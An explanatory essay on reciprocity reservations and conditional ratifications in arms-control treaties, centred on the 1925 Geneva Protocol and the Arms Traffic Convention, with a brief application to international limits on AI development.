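# Reciprocity reservations: arms-control duties that depend on what rival states do

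## Three ways to tie a treaty duty to a rival's conduct

A reciprocity reservation is a statement a state makes when it accepts a treaty, making its duties depend on whether other states have joined the treaty or obey it. Governments have used these reservations mainly for rules about weapons, because a state that follows a rule its enemy ignores may lose a war as a result. They can also write such a condition into the treaty itself, or make their ratification take effect only after a rival's does.

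The main historical case is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war. Many states joined with reservations that bound them only toward other parties, and only as long as an enemy and its allies obeyed the treaty. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, counted 146 parties as of April 2025 and noted that most have withdrawn their reservations.

Governments considering limits on AI development face the same choice, with the United States and China in the position of the armed rival. They have to decide whether their promise to limit development should depend on either country joining the agreement and complying with it.

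### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A government usually takes several steps before a treaty binds it, starting with its representative signing the text. Signing an important multilateral treaty (one among many states) does not normally commit the state to the treaty's rules. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the signature authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the process. But under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main code of rules on how treaties work, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

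The next step is ratification, in which the state formally tells other states that it consents to the treaty. The delay after signature gives the government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. The delay can last decades, as when the United States signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 and ratified it in 1975. A state that never signed can join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

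The state then deposits the document with a depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's papers and notifies the other states. The UN Secretary-General often fills this role for large modern treaties, and the French government does so for the Geneva Protocol. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, deposit establishes the state's consent.

Even then, the treaty may not have entered into force, which is when it becomes legally binding. Negotiators can choose any rule for this. They commonly require a fixed number of ratifications, and some treaties also require that a certain category of states be among them. If they set no rule, the Vienna Convention requires every negotiating state to consent first. A state that has ratified is a "contracting state" until the treaty enters into force for it, when it becomes a "party".

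States outside a treaty have no duties or rights under it unless they agree to them. But a treaty's rule can become customary law, which binds outsiders too. Zanders reports that most countries and scholars now think the Geneva Protocol's ban has done so.

A state may add a reservation when it signs, ratifies or accedes to a treaty. The Vienna Convention defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, whatever its name, meant "to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions" as they apply to that state. A state may not make a reservation that the treaty forbids or that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states can object, but a state that doesn't do so within twelve months is usually treated as having accepted the reservation. The reserving state can later withdraw it without anyone's consent.

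If a reservation frees one party from a rule in its dealings with a second party, it also frees the second from that rule, to the same extent, in its dealings with the first. The second party does not have to write a reservation of its own. Duties among the other parties stay the same.

Reservations can also be made only to treaties with more than two parties. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, settled this in guidance that circulates as the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*. If one party to a two-state treaty announces after signature that it wants different terms, the guidance treats this as a request to change the treaty, not as a reservation. So an example about two rivals needs a treaty with other members.

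### Why a state fears being the only one bound

Some legal duties apply regardless of a rival's conduct. The Geneva Conventions, which are separate from the Geneva Protocol, require states to protect people such as prisoners and the wounded "in all circumstances". But the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) argues that states, combatants and societies still judge fairness in war partly by whether the other side holds back too.

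Suppose two neighbours, Aldova and Brenland, distrust each other and each hold stocks of a new poison gas. Thirty other states have joined a treaty with two rules: no party may use the gas in war, and each party must destroy its stock within a year. Aldova is deciding whether to join. Its government would be glad to see both countries give up the gas, but it fears destroying its own stock while Brenland stays outside the treaty, or joins and hides a few hundred tonnes.

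An invented example shows how far that fear can outweigh a real wish for the ban. Suppose Aldova values mutual restraint at 3, restraint by Brenland alone at 2, restraint by neither at 1, and restraint by Aldova alone at −9. Let *p* be the chance that Brenland holds back. An unconditional promise is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 9, to Aldova. Making no promise is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The promise is better only if *p* is above 10/11, about 91 per cent, and few governments have that much confidence in an enemy. If the worst outcome were valued at 0 instead of −9, the promise would be better whenever *p* was above one half.

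Suppose Aldova now attaches a perfect condition to its promise, one that frees it as soon as Brenland fails to hold back and before any harm is done. The −9 becomes a 1, because Aldova never holds back alone. The promise is now worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, which is better than making no promise whenever *p* is above zero. The basic appeal of conditions is that they let a government make a promise when it could not safely make an unconditional one.

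This calculation assumes that Aldova prefers mutual restraint to being the only armed side. If it valued being the only armed side at 4, staying out would be worth 1 + 3*p*, and even a perfect condition would not persuade it to join unless its promise made Brenland more likely to hold back. Real conditions are also far from perfect. They remove different parts of the danger, and some shift the danger onto other states.

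### The party-only condition

Aldova could join and state that it owes the treaty's duties only to other parties. It would owe them to the thirty existing parties at once, but to Brenland only while Brenland is a party. This condition alone would not end Aldova's duties to Brenland if Brenland violated the treaty.

The statement limits what Aldova owes the other thirty parties, even though Brenland has no rights under a treaty it has not joined. If Aldova had promised them never to use the gas against anyone, an attack on Brenland's army would break that promise, and any of the thirty could hold Aldova to account. With the party-only condition, the same attack breaks no treaty promise.

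While Brenland stays out, the treaty gives people on both sides of the border no added protection. Aldova is exposed to Brenland's gas but remains legally free to respond with gas or to use it first. Some people may never gain that protection. Zanders points out that the Geneva Protocol, whose parties accept the ban "as between themselves", did not restrain a party fighting a colony or an insurgent group, because neither could join as a state.

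The condition works tolerably well for the rule against use, since an army can refrain from using gas against one enemy while using it against another. It hardly works for the rule on stocks. If Aldova owes Portugal a duty to destroy its gas, it cannot fulfil that duty and still keep the gas for use against Brenland.

### The joining condition

Under a joining condition, Aldova has no duty toward anyone until Brenland joins the treaty. Brenland's ratification is the trigger, the event that activates the condition. After that, Aldova has an ordinary duty that continues even if Brenland later cheats, and Aldova can leave only in the ways the treaty or the general law allows.

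Such a condition can go in the treaty itself or in one state's ratification, and the choice matters a lot to the other thirty states. If negotiators write it into the article on entry into force, the treaty binds nobody until Brenland ratifies. Alternatively, Aldova can deposit a conditional ratification that takes effect only once Brenland has ratified too, and the thirty can go ahead without waiting for Brenland.

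A conditional ratification serves much the same purpose as a reservation, but lawyers do not count it as one. In *Third report on reservations to treaties*, Pellet (1998), the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, explained that a reservation changes how the treaty applies to the state that makes it, whereas a conditional ratification only postpones the treaty, which then applies in full.

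This condition protects Aldova better than the other two from disarming while Brenland stays outside the treaty, but it leaves the other states worse off. If the condition applies only to Aldova's duty, they must give up the gas while their neighbours Aldova and Brenland keep theirs. If it is in the entry-into-force article, no state has to give up anything. Brenland can delay Aldova's duty, or in the second case the whole treaty, by doing nothing.

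If Brenland sets the same condition in return, whether the two ever start depends on the exact wording. If each promises to begin "when the other has deposited its ratification", both duties begin on the day the second ratification is deposited. If each waits until the other "is already bound", neither duty will ever begin. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has ratified must still not defeat the treaty's purpose while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

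*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) found that reciprocity is stronger when both warring sides have ratified the relevant treaty, which is a reason for Aldova to wait for Brenland to ratify. But it also found that democracies that ratified were more likely to comply, while ratification made no difference to the behaviour of non-democracies. So if Brenland is a dictatorship, its ratification gives Aldova a shared rule to enforce but little evidence that Brenland will comply. A joining condition protects Aldova if Brenland stays out of the treaty, but not if Brenland joins and cheats.

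### The release condition

Under a release condition, by contrast, the duty begins at once, and a violation ends or suspends it. Once Aldova and Brenland have both joined, neither may use the gas. If Brenland then uses it, Aldova may use it against Brenland but remains bound toward the thirty other states. States have often worded the condition to cover a rival's allies as well. If Corvia uses the gas while fighting on Brenland's side, Aldova may then use it against Brenland, even if Brenland has not used it.

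In Pellet's classification, this is a true reservation because it excludes the treaty's effect in certain circumstances. It is therefore also reciprocal, so once Aldova's reservation is in force between the two neighbours, Brenland can claim the same release against Aldova without making a reservation of its own.

If Aldova obeys the treaty and Brenland doesn't, Aldova is exposed until the condition is triggered, which may take a gas attack on Aldova's own troops. The condition then lets Aldova retaliate, but it can prevent an attack only if Brenland expects retaliation and holds back because of it.

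That hope depends on Aldova still having some gas. The treaty's two rules work against each other, because a state that has destroyed its stock gains the legal right to retaliate but has no gas to do it with. This kind of release condition fits best with a treaty that bans use but allows possession, such as the Geneva Protocol. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, an overview by a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, describes the outcome as a no-first-use agreement, under which the parties may keep the weapons but may not use them first.

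Someone also has to decide whether a violation took place. If the treaty sets up no inspectors or court, Aldova decides for itself in the middle of a war, perhaps based on a report from a frightened field commander who has seen yellow smoke. If Aldova is wrong or lying, Brenland's soldiers and villagers are exposed even though they have broken no rule.

### The same conditions in an AI agreement

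In the AI case, Aldova could be a country such as Britain or Japan that promises no company on its soil will train AI systems beyond some limit, and Brenland could be the United States or China. The United States and China could also fill both roles. The party-only condition does not work here, because a system that nobody has trained is unavailable against parties and non-parties alike, just like the destroyed gas.

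The two remaining conditions both have a serious defect here. Under a joining condition, the limit might never take effect, since one government could delay it for years by not joining. Under a release condition, the limit takes effect, but a country that complies may learn of a violation only after the violator has trained its system. The complying country would then be legally free of the limit, but it could not recover the months of development it gave up.

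## How the 1925 Geneva Protocol and its reservations worked

The Geneva Protocol began as a proposal to ban exports of poison gas. In May 1925, the League of Nations brought 44 delegations to Geneva to write a treaty on the international arms trade. The United States attended even though it was not a League member. Zanders, who traced the talks through the League's archives, reports that the leader of the American delegation, Congressman Theodore Burton, proposed the ban on 7 May. Poland's delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, immediately asked the conference to treat germ weapons the same way.

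### From an export ban to a ban on use

Burton himself pointed out two difficulties with an export ban. Many war gases were also ordinary industrial chemicals, so someone would have to decide which counted as weapons. The ban would also treat countries unequally, because a country with a chemical industry could still make its own gas while a country without one could no longer buy any. Smaller states would lose the means to retaliate unless they built gas factories, which was the opposite of what the League wanted.

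The draft arms treaty allowed governments to license exports of weapons whose use international law did not prohibit, so the conference's lawyers had to decide whether the law already prohibited the use of gas, and they couldn't agree. The peace treaty of 1919 denied gas to Germany, and five powers had signed a ban in Washington in 1922, but it had never entered into force.

When the military committee discussed the question in late May, nearly every delegate thought that a trade ban was worth little without a ban on use. But a ban on use raised the problem of Soviet Russia, which had declined its invitation and had accepted no limits on gas anywhere else. Italy's General de Marinis predicted that Russia would insist on reservations about gas if it ever joined. Admiral de Souza e Silva of Brazil argued that a powerful state outside the agreement would endanger even the members that produced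 gas. The committee recommended a special conference, which Russia might be persuaded to attend.

Switzerland objected that this would delay any progress. On 5 June Burton agreed and suggested that the states present adopt a short text, modelled on the Washington ban, and leave it open for others to sign. He added that President Coolidge would call his own conference if this one could not act. The delegates agreed. Three days later Sosnkowski noticed that the draft left out germ weapons and gave a long speech about cholera, plague and ruined orchards. Burton immediately accepted Sosnkowski's amendment to include them, although his instructions did not cover the subject. The conference approved the final text unanimously on 10 June, and the first states signed it a week later.

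The delegates named France as depositary, partly because an earlier arms-trade treaty had done so and partly because they feared that any mention of the League would turn the US Senate against the text. The Senate took almost fifty years to approve the protocol.

### "As between themselves"

The Protocol's official English text is barely a page long. It does not provide for inspectors, a court or withdrawal. In its main sentence, the parties accept the ban on gas, extend it to germ warfare, and "agree to be bound as between themselves".

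The last three words first appeared in a draft that Hugh Gibson, another American delegate, put forward in late May. They turn what sounds like a general ban into promises between pairs of states. Because this party-only condition is in the treaty itself, it applied to every party, whether or not that party made a reservation. It also partly answered the worry about Russia, since no state would owe Russia any restraint until it joined.

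The Protocol also enters into force between pairs of states. From the day a signatory deposits its ratification, it is bound toward states that have "already deposited their ratifications". The treaty requires no minimum number of ratifications, and no particular state has to join first.

The duties between any two states began when the later of the two joined. Hansard (1955), the record of debates in the British Parliament, lists joining dates for most of the states that had joined by that year. France was the first to deposit its ratification, on 9 May 1926, and had no other party to owe duties to until Liberia acceded almost eleven months later, in April 1927. Venezuela became the second signatory to ratify on 8 February 1928, the date usually given for the Protocol's general entry into force. By the end of 1930, 28 states on the list had joined, making 378 pairs (28 × 27 ÷ 2).

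With this design, a holdout could not block the treaty, so France and Italy could be bound to each other while Russia stayed out. But a country that mainly feared Russia gained little until Russia joined, on 5 April 1928. Poland, Finland and Romania, which all bordered Russia, ratified within the next seventeen months, though the dates alone don't prove that they had been waiting for it to join.

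### The French, Soviet and British reservations

France set the pattern when it ratified with a two-part reservation, described in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol: Summary and Analysis*, a commentary on NTI's website. The first part bound France only toward other parties to the treaty, which the treaty already provided. The second released France from its duties toward an enemy state if that state's armed forces or its allies did not observe the ban.

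The Soviet Union followed in 1928. *Gas in Warfare* (1928), a cable from Moscow printed in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, reported that the government had ratified the Protocol but kept its freedom to retaliate against violators. An early-1990s American list of the Protocol's parties gives the Soviet reservation the same two codes as the French one. De Marinis had correctly expected a Soviet reservation, though France had already made one by then.

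Britain ratified the Protocol on 9 April 1930 with the same two conditions, which Hansard records. Under the party-only condition, the King was bound "only towards those Powers and States which have both signed and ratified", or which had acceded. Britain therefore had no obligations under the Protocol to the United States, which had signed but not ratified.

The release condition applied "towards any Power at enmity with Him" if that power's forces, or "the armed forces of whose allies", did "not respect the prohibitions". A good deal depends on these few phrases:

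- Britain was released only toward an enemy. If Germany used gas in a war with Britain, Britain would still have owed its duties to neutral Sweden.
- The victim did not have to be British. On the plain words, a gas attack by an enemy on some third country would have been enough.
- Britain stopped being bound by the Protocol as a whole, including the part on germs. It could therefore have answered a gas attack with disease without breaking the treaty.
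- The wording set no limit on the scale of the reply. Nor did it include a date or an event after which the duty would resume.
- Nobody outside the British government had to confirm that an attack had taken place.

Other governments adjusted the formula to their own enemies. The depositary's record published in 1971 shows that the release condition Israel set when it joined in 1969 also covered violations by "regular or irregular forces or groups or individuals operating from" an enemy's territory. Mongolia's reservation of 1968 depended on who the victim was. If any state violated the ban against Mongolia or its allies, Mongolia would no longer be bound toward that state. A violation by an enemy's ally would release Mongolia only toward that ally.

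Democratic Kampuchea, the Cambodian government in exile, acceded in 1983 without the condition that the Protocol bound it only toward other parties. The United Nations Treaty Series (1987) records that the government reserved the right to consider the Protocol no longer binding toward an enemy whose forces or allies broke the ban. This wording seems to let the government decide whether to be released, whereas Britain's and Israel's conditions took effect automatically.

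The French model, which had both conditions, was by far the most common. On the American list, 31 states have both conditions, three have only the release condition, and none has only the party-only condition. The list is incomplete, since it omits Israel. The absence of states with only the party-only condition makes sense if governments saw that the treaty already contained that rule.

### The Dutch and American versions

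The Netherlands ratified in October 1930 with a narrower reservation, and the United States adopted the same kind in 1975. Under it, if an enemy or its ally breaks the ban, the state may use gas against that enemy but still may not use germ weapons. According to the American list's summary, any breach of the Protocol triggers this exception, so the state could answer a germ attack with gas but not with germs. Neither state added a condition limiting its duties to other parties, and neither needed one, because the treaty itself gave them no duties toward non-parties, even on germ weapons.

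The long American delay explains part of this wording. According to the NTI commentary, the Senate's foreign relations committee supported the Protocol after 1925, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied hard against it, and it never reached a vote. George Bunn's *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* quotes an Army manual that still described the treaty as "not binding on this country". In November 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons entirely and promised to send the Protocol back to the Senate. By then the government no longer wanted a right to retaliate with germs, and its 1970 draft reservation kept only the right to answer a chemical attack.

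The Senate committee held up ratification for another four years because of tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. The administration argued that the Protocol did not cover them, but the committee rejected that interpretation. In a 1974 compromise, the administration kept its legal view but promised, as a matter of policy, not to use either substance first in war, with listed exceptions such as rescuing a downed pilot. The full Senate then approved the Protocol unanimously, and the United States deposited its ratification on 10 April 1975.

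Disagreement over tear gas was also a serious problem for release conditions, because states that disagree about what a treaty bans will also disagree about when someone has broken it. Britain had held in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas, but in 1970 it exempted CS, the type the Americans were using. In 1969 the UN General Assembly had voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that international law forbade the use of all chemical agents in war. If a country that shared the Assembly's view had a British-style reservation, and its enemy fired tear gas believing this to be legal, the country could claim a right to reply with mustard gas.

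### China's declaration of 1952

China first joined the Protocol in August 1929, under the Nationalist government, and the American list shows no reservation for that accession. The Communist government later reviewed its predecessor's treaties and decided to recognise this one. It announced the decision on 13 July 1952, during the Korean War, amid allegations that United Nations forces had used germ weapons.

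A dispute over the Protocol had just arisen in the Security Council. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* recounts that American diplomats were in an awkward position because their country had not ratified it. On 20 June they proposed a resolution asking the Red Cross to investigate the allegations. China's declaration confirming its acceptance of the Protocol came three weeks later.

The People's Republic of China promised to observe the Protocol "subject to reciprocal application" by the other parties, according to the depositary's English summary. Foreign minister Zhou Enlai cabled the full statement to the United Nations, which printed it in Russian as *Каблограмма министра иностранных дел Центрального народного правительства Китайской Народной Республики* (1952). In the Russian version, China promises to observe the Protocol strictly, on condition that all the other parties observe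 it in return.

The American list codes China's declaration as an ordinary French-style reservation, but the declaration doesn't mention enemies or allies. Read literally, "all" could free China from the ban toward everyone as soon as any one party broke it, even in a war that didn't involve China. The wording is also narrower than France's in one respect, because it refers only to other parties. If an enemy's ally had never joined the treaty, its use of gas would not trigger the condition. Zhou is unlikely to have intended either result. The declaration was probably a short political statement drafted without such cases in mind.

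### Reservations inherited by former colonies

Britain's ratification covered all its colonies, but not India or the self-governing dominions, which joined separately. The British conditions therefore applied in places such as Singapore and Botswana long before they became states. At independence, a former colony could either notify the depositary that it was continuing the treaty, which lawyers call succession, or accede as a new party.

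On the American list, seven countries joined by succession and have both British conditions: the Bahamas, Botswana, Burma, Guyana, the Seychelles, Singapore and Swaziland. Suriname, a Dutch colony until 1975, has the Dutch release, which covers only gas. A newly independent government could thus inherit a right to retaliate with gas under terms that officials in London or The Hague had written decades earlier.

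Former British colonies handled the reservations differently. Malta and Mauritius succeeded to Britain's ratification but are listed with no reservation. Ghana and Kenya acceded in their own right without conditions, while Nigeria acceded in 1968 and wrote its own version of both British reservations. The depositary's record includes Nigeria's full text but none for countries that joined by succession, so readers had to look up Britain's reservations to learn Singapore's terms.

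### An example with three states

The differences between these reservations are clearest when an enemy's ally uses gas. Suppose A is at war with B and B's ally C. A and B are parties to the Protocol, but C is not. Only A has made a reservation. The example covers only what the Protocol permits, not customary law.

Before anyone uses gas, the legal position is the same under every reservation. A and B may not use it on each other, but A and C may, because A and C have made no promise to each other.

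C then shells A's troops with mustard gas, while B uses none. A was already free to use gas on C and still is. Whether it may now attack B depends on its reservation:

| A's terms | What A may use on B after C's attack |
|---|---|
| No reservation | Nothing |
| Party-only condition alone | Nothing |
| French, Soviet or British type | Gas or germs |
| Dutch or American type | Gas only |
| Mongolia's wording | Nothing |
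| China's wording of 1952, read literally | Nothing |

Under a British-style reservation, B's soldiers lose their protection if B's ally C uses gas, even though C broke no law because it never accepted the ban. The British wording doesn't limit the reservation to allies that are parties to the treaty. B might argue that such a limit is implied, because a state can't fail to "respect" a rule it never agreed to. But that reading would let a state keep its protection while an ally outside the treaty used gas on its behalf, which the clause seems meant to prevent.

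A reservation works in both directions, so B may use A's own release condition against A. Suppose A is the first to use gas, attacking C on the first day of the war. This breaks no promise. But if C's lawful use of gas would have released A from its duty toward B, then A's lawful use of gas should release B from its duty toward A. A's freedom to use gas against C is therefore less valuable than it seems, because by using it A may lose the protection that B owed it.

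The outcome is less clear if C attacks first with gas and A then retaliates against B. If A's permitted reply counts as failing to respect the ban, B may also use gas, and the treaty no longer restrains anyone in this war. If it doesn't count, B may not answer A's gas attacks in kind, even though B did nothing wrong. None of the reservations quoted here deals with this case.

### Whether retaliation needed a reservation at all

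Zanders argues that the Protocol would have allowed retaliation even without the reservations. On this view, the Protocol is a contract among its parties that stops applying once one of them breaks it, so the victim may reply with the banned weapons. The reservations would only have emphasised what the words "as between themselves" already meant.

Others give the reservations a larger role in making the Protocol a no-first-use agreement. NTI attributes this effect to the reservations and the Protocol's "contractual character" together. The NTI commentary attributes it to the reservations alone, and notes that countries such as Germany, Switzerland and Mexico made none. If the commentary is right, those countries had given up the freedom to retaliate against a violator, which France kept, whereas on Zanders's reading they had it too.

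The wording of the treaty supports only half of Zanders's argument. The phrase "as between themselves" specifies who is owed the duty, but the Protocol has no provision on what happens after a violation. A right to retaliate would have to come from the general law on broken treaties.

The Dutch and American reservations also pose a problem for Zanders's reading, in which any violation ends the contract. Both countries meant to keep observing the germ-warfare ban toward other parties even after an attack. On this reading, that promise would lapse just when it was needed. Zanders could reply that a state claiming release from only the gas ban has waived its release from the germ ban, and this seems a fair answer.

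Suppose A and B are parties to the Protocol, and B's ally C, which is not, attacks A with gas. On the contract theory, A still may not use gas against B, because B has broken nothing and C cannot break a contract it never joined. France, the Soviet Union and Britain were free to use gas against a state in B's position only because they had reserved that right. The reservations therefore changed the law, at least for attacks by allies outside the treaty.

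For attacks by the enemy itself, the disagreement matters less than it seems to, because each state can rely on the other's reservation. Poland made no reservation, but it could have relied on the Soviet one if the Soviet Union had attacked it with gas. Two states that had both joined without reservations, such as Poland and Germany, had none to rely on. If Germany had used gas on Poland, Poland's right to reply in kind would have depended entirely on the general law.

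## Ratifications that wait for rivals

The Geneva Protocol could bind two states to each other even if a third had not joined. Governments made other arms treaties of the period depend on whether particular states joined, either in the treaty's text or in their own ratifications. The Arms Traffic Convention, signed in Geneva on the same day as the Protocol, received more ratifications than it needed but never took effect.

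### How one outsider could switch off the Hague rules

An early version of this condition applied during war, after the treaty was in force. Two peace conferences at The Hague, in 1899 and 1907, wrote down much of the law of war. Article 2 of the main code for armies, the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907, National Security Archive copy), limits the rules to wars between parties, "and then only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". Lawyers call this a general participation clause.

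The 1899 ban on gas shells had a similar clause. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as published by the ICRC, bound its parties in a war among themselves only until a state outside the declaration joined one side.

Suppose five countries are fighting five others, and nine of the ten have joined a treaty. Under a party-only condition like the Protocol's, the rules still cover 20 of the 25 pairs of enemies, but under a general participation clause they cover none.

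The clause made some sense because allied armies fight side by side, and a commander can hardly fire gas shells at one regiment and spare the next. But it also let the smallest belligerent release all the others from the rules, and a government that wanted to escape them needed only to find an ally that had never joined the treaty.

This was a problem in the First World War. Toman, a legal scholar, notes that Montenegro had not joined the Geneva Convention of the time, so in strict law the convention could not apply to the conflict. The United States never joined the gas declaration, so the declaration stopped binding anyone when the country entered the war in April 1917, though both sides had already been using gas for two years.

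After the Second World War, the defence at Nuremberg argued that the 1907 code had never applied, because several of the countries at war were not parties. In the judgment, reproduced on the French history website PHDN, the judges said they did not need to decide this, because by 1939 the rules had become customary law and bound every country. Defendants at later Nuremberg trials raised the same objection, also without success.

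### The gas ban that France refused because of submarines

The next condition was in an article on entry into force. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan signed a treaty in Washington that banned the use of gas in war. Under article 6 of the text printed as the US State Department's *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922), the treaty would take effect "on the deposit of all the ratifications". The US Senate approved it within two months. France never ratified it, so the five governments never deposited their ratifications and the treaty never took effect.

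France objected to the treaty's submarine rules, not its gas rules. The submarine rules forbade the use of submarines against merchant shipping and allowed any country to try an offending crew member as if for piracy. Zanders reports that misgivings about these rules led France to refuse ratification. Because the treaty covered both subjects and could take effect only if all five signatories ratified it, France's refusal blocked the gas rules as well.

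The refusal also held up countries that had not been in Washington. According to Zanders, Colombia and Australia wanted the League of Nations to recommend the treaty to all its members, but the United States could not invite others to join until the five had ratified. Colombia's delegate suggested that the League write its own ban. Norway's delegate objected that war could be abolished but not made humane, and the League sent the question to a commission, which decided not to act. Five Central American states included a gas ban in their own treaty in February 1923, and it was in force by November 1924.

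### Sixteen ratifications, but not fourteen

The Arms Traffic Convention was the League's second attempt to regulate weapons exports. Zanders recounts that 28 countries signed a first convention in 1919, but the United States ignored it and it failed. The League concluded that any replacement had to include the United States.

The new convention would have supervised the international arms trade and made it more public. Early in the 1925 conference, a speaker asked "how many countries, or which countries" would have to join before it took effect, according to a transcript in the Qatar Digital Library. Article 41, in the Qatar Digital Library's *Arms Traffic Convention*, required fourteen powers to ratify but did not specify which ones. The convention would take effect four months after France, the depositary, announced that it had the fourteen ratifications.

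Governments then named the states whose ratification they were waiting for. In November 1926 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that it would be "inadvisable to ratify" unless the other arms-producing states did so simultaneously. Hansard (1926) lists the eleven governments he had approached: Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Their replies gave him no immediate prospect of success.

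By 1930 Britain had ratified anyway, on condition that nine other states did too. Hansard for that year lists the nine, which are Chamberlain's eleven without France and the Netherlands, probably because those two had ratified in the meantime. In December 1929 Chamberlain's successor, Arthur Henderson, had said that they were the only arms-producing countries known to have ratified. He added that Austria was about to ratify (Hansard 1929), but it never did.

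The parliamentary answers differ on France. The 1930 answer lists nine ratifications and treats all but Britain's and Poland's as unconditional. The February 1931 answer (Hansard, 1931) lists twelve, adding Denmark, Sweden and Australia, and describes those three, Britain and France as waiting for "certain other Powers". The later answer is almost certainly right about France, because American diplomats also listed it among the conditional ratifiers in 1936. Britain had apparently stopped waiting for France even though France's own ratification still depended on another state.

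Poland's reservation, by contrast, suspended two articles of the convention but did not delay the rest. SIPRI's *Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute, also lists reservations or declarations for Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Romania. Like Poland, all four bordered the Soviet Union, so theirs were probably similar.

The United States came last, on 15 June 1934, when the Senate approved the convention with a proviso. Under the proviso, quoted in the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)*, the convention would take effect for the United States only once it was in force for Belgium, the British Empire, Czechoslovakia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and the Soviet Union.

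SIPRI counts sixteen ratifications in all. It marks the American one as free of reservations, which the diplomatic papers contradict. With that corrected, the sixteen divide as follows:

| Terms of ratification | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Canada, China, Egypt, Iraq, Liberia, Netherlands, Spain, Venezuela | 8 |
| Two articles suspended | Poland, probably Latvia | 2 |
| Waiting for other states | Australia, Britain, Denmark, France, Sweden, United States | 6 |

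These figures fit Anthony Eden's statement to Parliament in June 1934 that nine ratifications and accessions were effective (Hansard 1934). The nine would be the eight unconditional ones and Poland's.

France would not count the conditional ratifications. *The Chargé in France (Marriner) to the Secretary of State* reports that the French foreign ministry said so in August 1935. Washington then complained that France had accepted the British and Swedish papers but refused the American ones. A ministry official replied that France was only keeping the British and Swedish papers in custody and would gladly keep the American ones too. *The Ambassador in France (Straus) to the Secretary of State* explains that the League's secretariat had read "fourteen" to mean fourteen ratifications without reservation.

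On that reading, the convention had eight ratifications, or ten if the secretariat overlooked the Polish and Latvian reservations. It would have entered into force if four to six of the waiting states had dropped their conditions. A convention that barred such conditions might still have failed, because Britain and the United States might have refused to ratify it.

The waiting states were waiting for one another, but also for states that never ratified. Of the nine states on Britain's list, Spain ratified outright, Sweden and the United States ratified conditionally, and the other six (Austria, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Germany, Italy and Japan) signed but never ratified. The American list included five of those six, as well as the Soviet Union, which never signed. Even if the secretariat had counted every conditional ratification, neither Britain's conditions nor those of the United States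 would have been met.

A conditional ratification was still useful at home because it let the government say it had ratified. Sir John Simon, then foreign secretary, didn't mention the condition when a member asked about the convention in July 1934. He answered that Britain had "already ratified" and had consistently urged other countries to do the same (Hansard, 1934).

### Why the Protocol got further

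The Protocol and the Convention had the same depositary and many of the same signatories. But the Protocol's duties took effect between any two states once both had joined, and 28 states had joined by the end of 1930.

The Protocol would have met a requirement of fourteen ratifications by 1930, because no state had made its ratification wait for another's, so the number itself was not the Convention's obstacle. Under the Protocol's rule, the Convention would have bound its eight unconditional ratifiers to one another, but only two of them, the Netherlands and Spain, were on Chamberlain's list of arms producers. Without the main exporters, the Convention could have done little to supervise arms exports.

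The larger difference was in what the two treaties required. A party to the Protocol could keep its gas and had to change nothing in peacetime, and most of the major powers had reserved the right to retaliate in kind if an enemy broke the ban. The Convention would have applied every day to the arms trade, where a competitor outside the system could take any customer who disliked the paperwork. A right to retaliate later would not have helped a factory that had lost its orders. This would explain why Britain, ratifying both treaties at about the same time, attached a release condition to the Protocol and a joining condition to the Convention.

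Arms buyers were also worried. Zanders notes that small countries lacked the industry to arm themselves quickly against an attack, and that the League's efforts to restrict arms transfers exposed this weakness. The delegates also quarrelled over "special zones" where the convention's rules would differ. Persia objected to including the Persian Gulf, and the British High Commissioner in Iraq objected to including Iraq.

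The Gulf dispute reached Washington nine years later, when the Senate added that American membership did not deny any Persian sovereignty there. In the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the Senate Committee*, Cordell Hull called this addition "highly objectionable", and the United States did not send its ratification to Paris for another year. The conditions kept the number of ratifications below fourteen, but a longer and more intrusive treaty would have had more difficulty winning ratifications than the Protocol even without them.

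### How three willing states can deadlock

Suppose Aldova, Brenland and Corvia all export arms, and all three want a treaty that would make them license their sales. Each is afraid to go first. Aldova ratifies on condition that the treaty already binds Brenland. Brenland sets the same condition about Corvia, and Corvia about Aldova.

In a hypothetical case, three states have ratified a treaty, but none of the ratifications has taken effect. Aldova will be bound only if Brenland is, Brenland only if Corvia is, and Corvia only if Aldova is. These conditions allow the treaty to bind either all three states or none of them. Because none is bound at the start, none becomes bound, even though all three governments want the treaty.

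If Corvia dropped its condition, Brenland's duty would start and then Aldova's. But Corvia would have to be bound first, which it feared. The American proviso of 1934 posed this problem, since it required the convention to be in force for Britain and the others before it could bind the United States.

A better rule is that all three ratifications take effect together when the last one arrives. No state is then bound before its rivals, so the deadlock disappears. Chamberlain's 1926 proposal for simultaneous ratification was similar.

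If Corvia's parliament votes the treaty down, the rule of a joint start means that Aldova and Brenland are not bound either, so Corvia has a veto. France was in this position after 1922.

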